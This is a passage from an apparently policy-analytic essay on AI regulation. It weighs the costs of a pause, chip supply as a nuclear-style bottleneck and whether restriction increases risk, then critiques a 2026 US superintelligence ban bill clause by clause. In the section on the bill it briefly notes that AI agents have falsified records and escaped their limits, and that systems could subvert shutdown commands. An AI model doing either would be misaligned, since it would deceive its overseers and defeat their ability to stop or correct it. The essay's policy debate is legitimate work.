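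If a disclosure law cost companies $100 million in all, that would be equivalent to about eight lives, since American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million. Even the more optimistic official should support the law if it removed one part in 100,000 of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is zero would need another reason to support it, such as its help against cyberattacks, which have already happened.

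The numbers in these examples are invented, which is a real difficulty for the pause because nobody knows whether AI will save a million lives a year or how many of those lives a pause would lose. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the 2025 paper that there is "no reliable way to quantify the benefits we forego" by restricting access to AI. They mean this as an objection to using cost-benefit analysis at all, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that a pause would sacrifice too much. Supporters of recombinant DNA research were in the same position in 1976, since the medicines they promised were as speculative as the hazards.

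Extinction is also permanent, while a two-year delay mostly postpones benefits, although patients who die in the meantime never receive them. This difference is a fair argument for accepting some delay, but it weakens as the delay gets longer and gives little support to an indefinite ban.

### Whether AI has a bottleneck like uranium

Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that requirement is hard to avoid. (A bomb can also use plutonium, but making plutonium takes a reactor and therefore uranium.) They argue that AI has no comparable physical requirement. The main techniques are public, and a rival state can match the best models within months, so controls would have to become steadily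 harsher to keep working.

AI restrictions could target the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a few companies. Training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC in turn depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The nuclear planners of 1946 had no supply this concentrated to control, because uranium ore lay under many countries. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they draw as much electricity as a city.

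Chips are a weaker bottleneck than this suggests. Every bomb needs its own supply of fissile material, whereas a trained model costs almost nothing to copy and takes far fewer chips to run than to train. Better methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every eight months, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years. It would then fall below a legal threshold of 10²⁵ unless officials kept lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules.

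Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that there is no physical bottleneck but mostly right about the erosion. Controlling chips could delay the spread of the newest abilities, perhaps by more than the few months they allow. Their figure comes from a world in which companies freely release open-weight models and sell access to closed ones, so it doesn't show how long the delay would be if governments guarded AI as strictly as plutonium. They would answer that such strict control is exactly the harm they object to, and that seems right.

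Their view of chip controls has also softened. In 2025 they listed hardware export controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. In 2026 they called American chip export controls "a modest intervention", because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports and reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. They still doubt that the controls prevent dangerous abilities from spreading widely. But they now treat the controls as an ordinary restriction on private companies, even though nobody has justified that restriction with a probability.

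### Whether restriction could make things worse

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor asserted that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. In 2025 they explained how restriction could make catastrophe more likely. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on the same model, and one flaw will expose them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. A government that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be unprepared if somebody stole a model or found a cheap way to train one. Only researchers at the permitted companies would have the access needed to study the models' safety.

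These mechanisms are plausible. They count most heavily against licensing systems that leave a few firms in charge, and less against a ban that covers everyone, because such a ban creates no privileged group. A ban in one country could still let developers in another take the lead. Sanders and Casar would try to prevent this with international agreements and export controls, but the Baruch plan failed in 1946 because one government refused its terms.

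Having more developers may also not reduce the danger of losing control, because each additional company might neglect its precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor have since admitted that they expected too much of companies in that respect. Nobody has a justified probability that more developers would reduce the danger, or that they would increase it.

Steel requires that the precautionary principle be applied consistently. If a plausible mechanism is enough for a danger to count against restriction, it must also be enough for a danger to count in favour of it. If a danger counts only when its probability can be justified, Narayanan and Kapoor must also drop the claim that nonproliferation increases risk. They could still argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, since liberty can be defended without a probability estimate. That position is coherent, but it is an argument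 about legitimacy, and they would have to give up the claim that restriction is also more dangerous.

They also worry that controls will grow. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each release or limit where AI researchers may travel. The demand is reasonable, and few supporters have answered it fully.

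However, the history they cite is mixed. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein first proposed to criminalise putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the law that Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. They also cite surveillance powers that lasted, which the FBI built up after terrorists began using dynamite. Restrictions on technology can be reversed, but encryption users waited years for this and nobody can count on it.

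### The superintelligence bill, part by part

The historical objection helps defend the disclosure laws, the EU's testing duties and the accord's audits, which would also make sense as law. Anyone who rejects these measures because the risk has no known probability would also have to reject the CFC ban, which put much tighter limits on what companies could sell. Defending the superintelligence bill takes more argument, though much less for some parts than for others.

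The bill tells the new department to remove dangerous abilities from AI systems, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Few customers want an AI system that won't switch off, so removing that ability would sacrifice little, as removing CFCs from hair spray did. AI agents have also already falsified records and escaped their limits. The ability to help make biological weapons would be harder to remove, because the same knowledge helps people who develop medicines. A rule against it would need exemptions, as the CFC ban did for asthma inhalers.

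The pause is broader and would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). The EU uses the same threshold to decide which companies must test their models, but the pause would use it to decide which companies must stop work. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that much computing to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until the new department had rules and a system of review. After that, companies would need the government's authorisation to develop such models and its approval to deploy them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). The scientists at Asilomar also paused before they had rules, but their pause lasted about seven months and stopped only two types of experiment.

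The widest provisions concern superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Their press release uses a much stricter standard, describing a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that already matches people at many kinds of office work might meet only the first definition.

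The bill would also ban "precursor" systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that a precursor characteristic is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. A system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. The first characteristic is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Since the sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies are developing now. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both claims can be true, because many chatbots are far weaker than the systems AI companies use for their own research.

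The phrase "could lead to" sets a standard close to the bare possibility of disaster, which would have stopped the Large Hadron Collider. There is better evidence for the danger from AI than there was for the danger from black holes, but the phrase does not require any evidence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Sanders telling reporters that he would rather people thought him an alarmist than negligent. That attitude is sensible for a precaution that requires little sacrifice, such as a smoke alarm, but it is not enough to justify a permanent ban on a technology whose benefits may be very large. The earlier cases do not justify one either, because in none of them did a government indefinitely stop a thriving industry over a harm whose final step nobody had seen or could model. Supporters of the ban have to show that the danger is serious enough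 to outweigh those benefits, which seems hard to do without at least a rough judgement of how likely it is.

The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. According to Landes, it was still in committee in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Unless the outgoing Congress passes it before its term ends in early January, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it. Trump has also said that his government will "only encourage superintelligence".

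Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Reason notes that the original bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrow bill would still restrict the use of AI that companies probably value most, so its economic cost would still be substantial. It would be easier to defend than the full ban if it defined the forbidden work, left other uses of AI alone and expired on a set date unless Congress renewed it.
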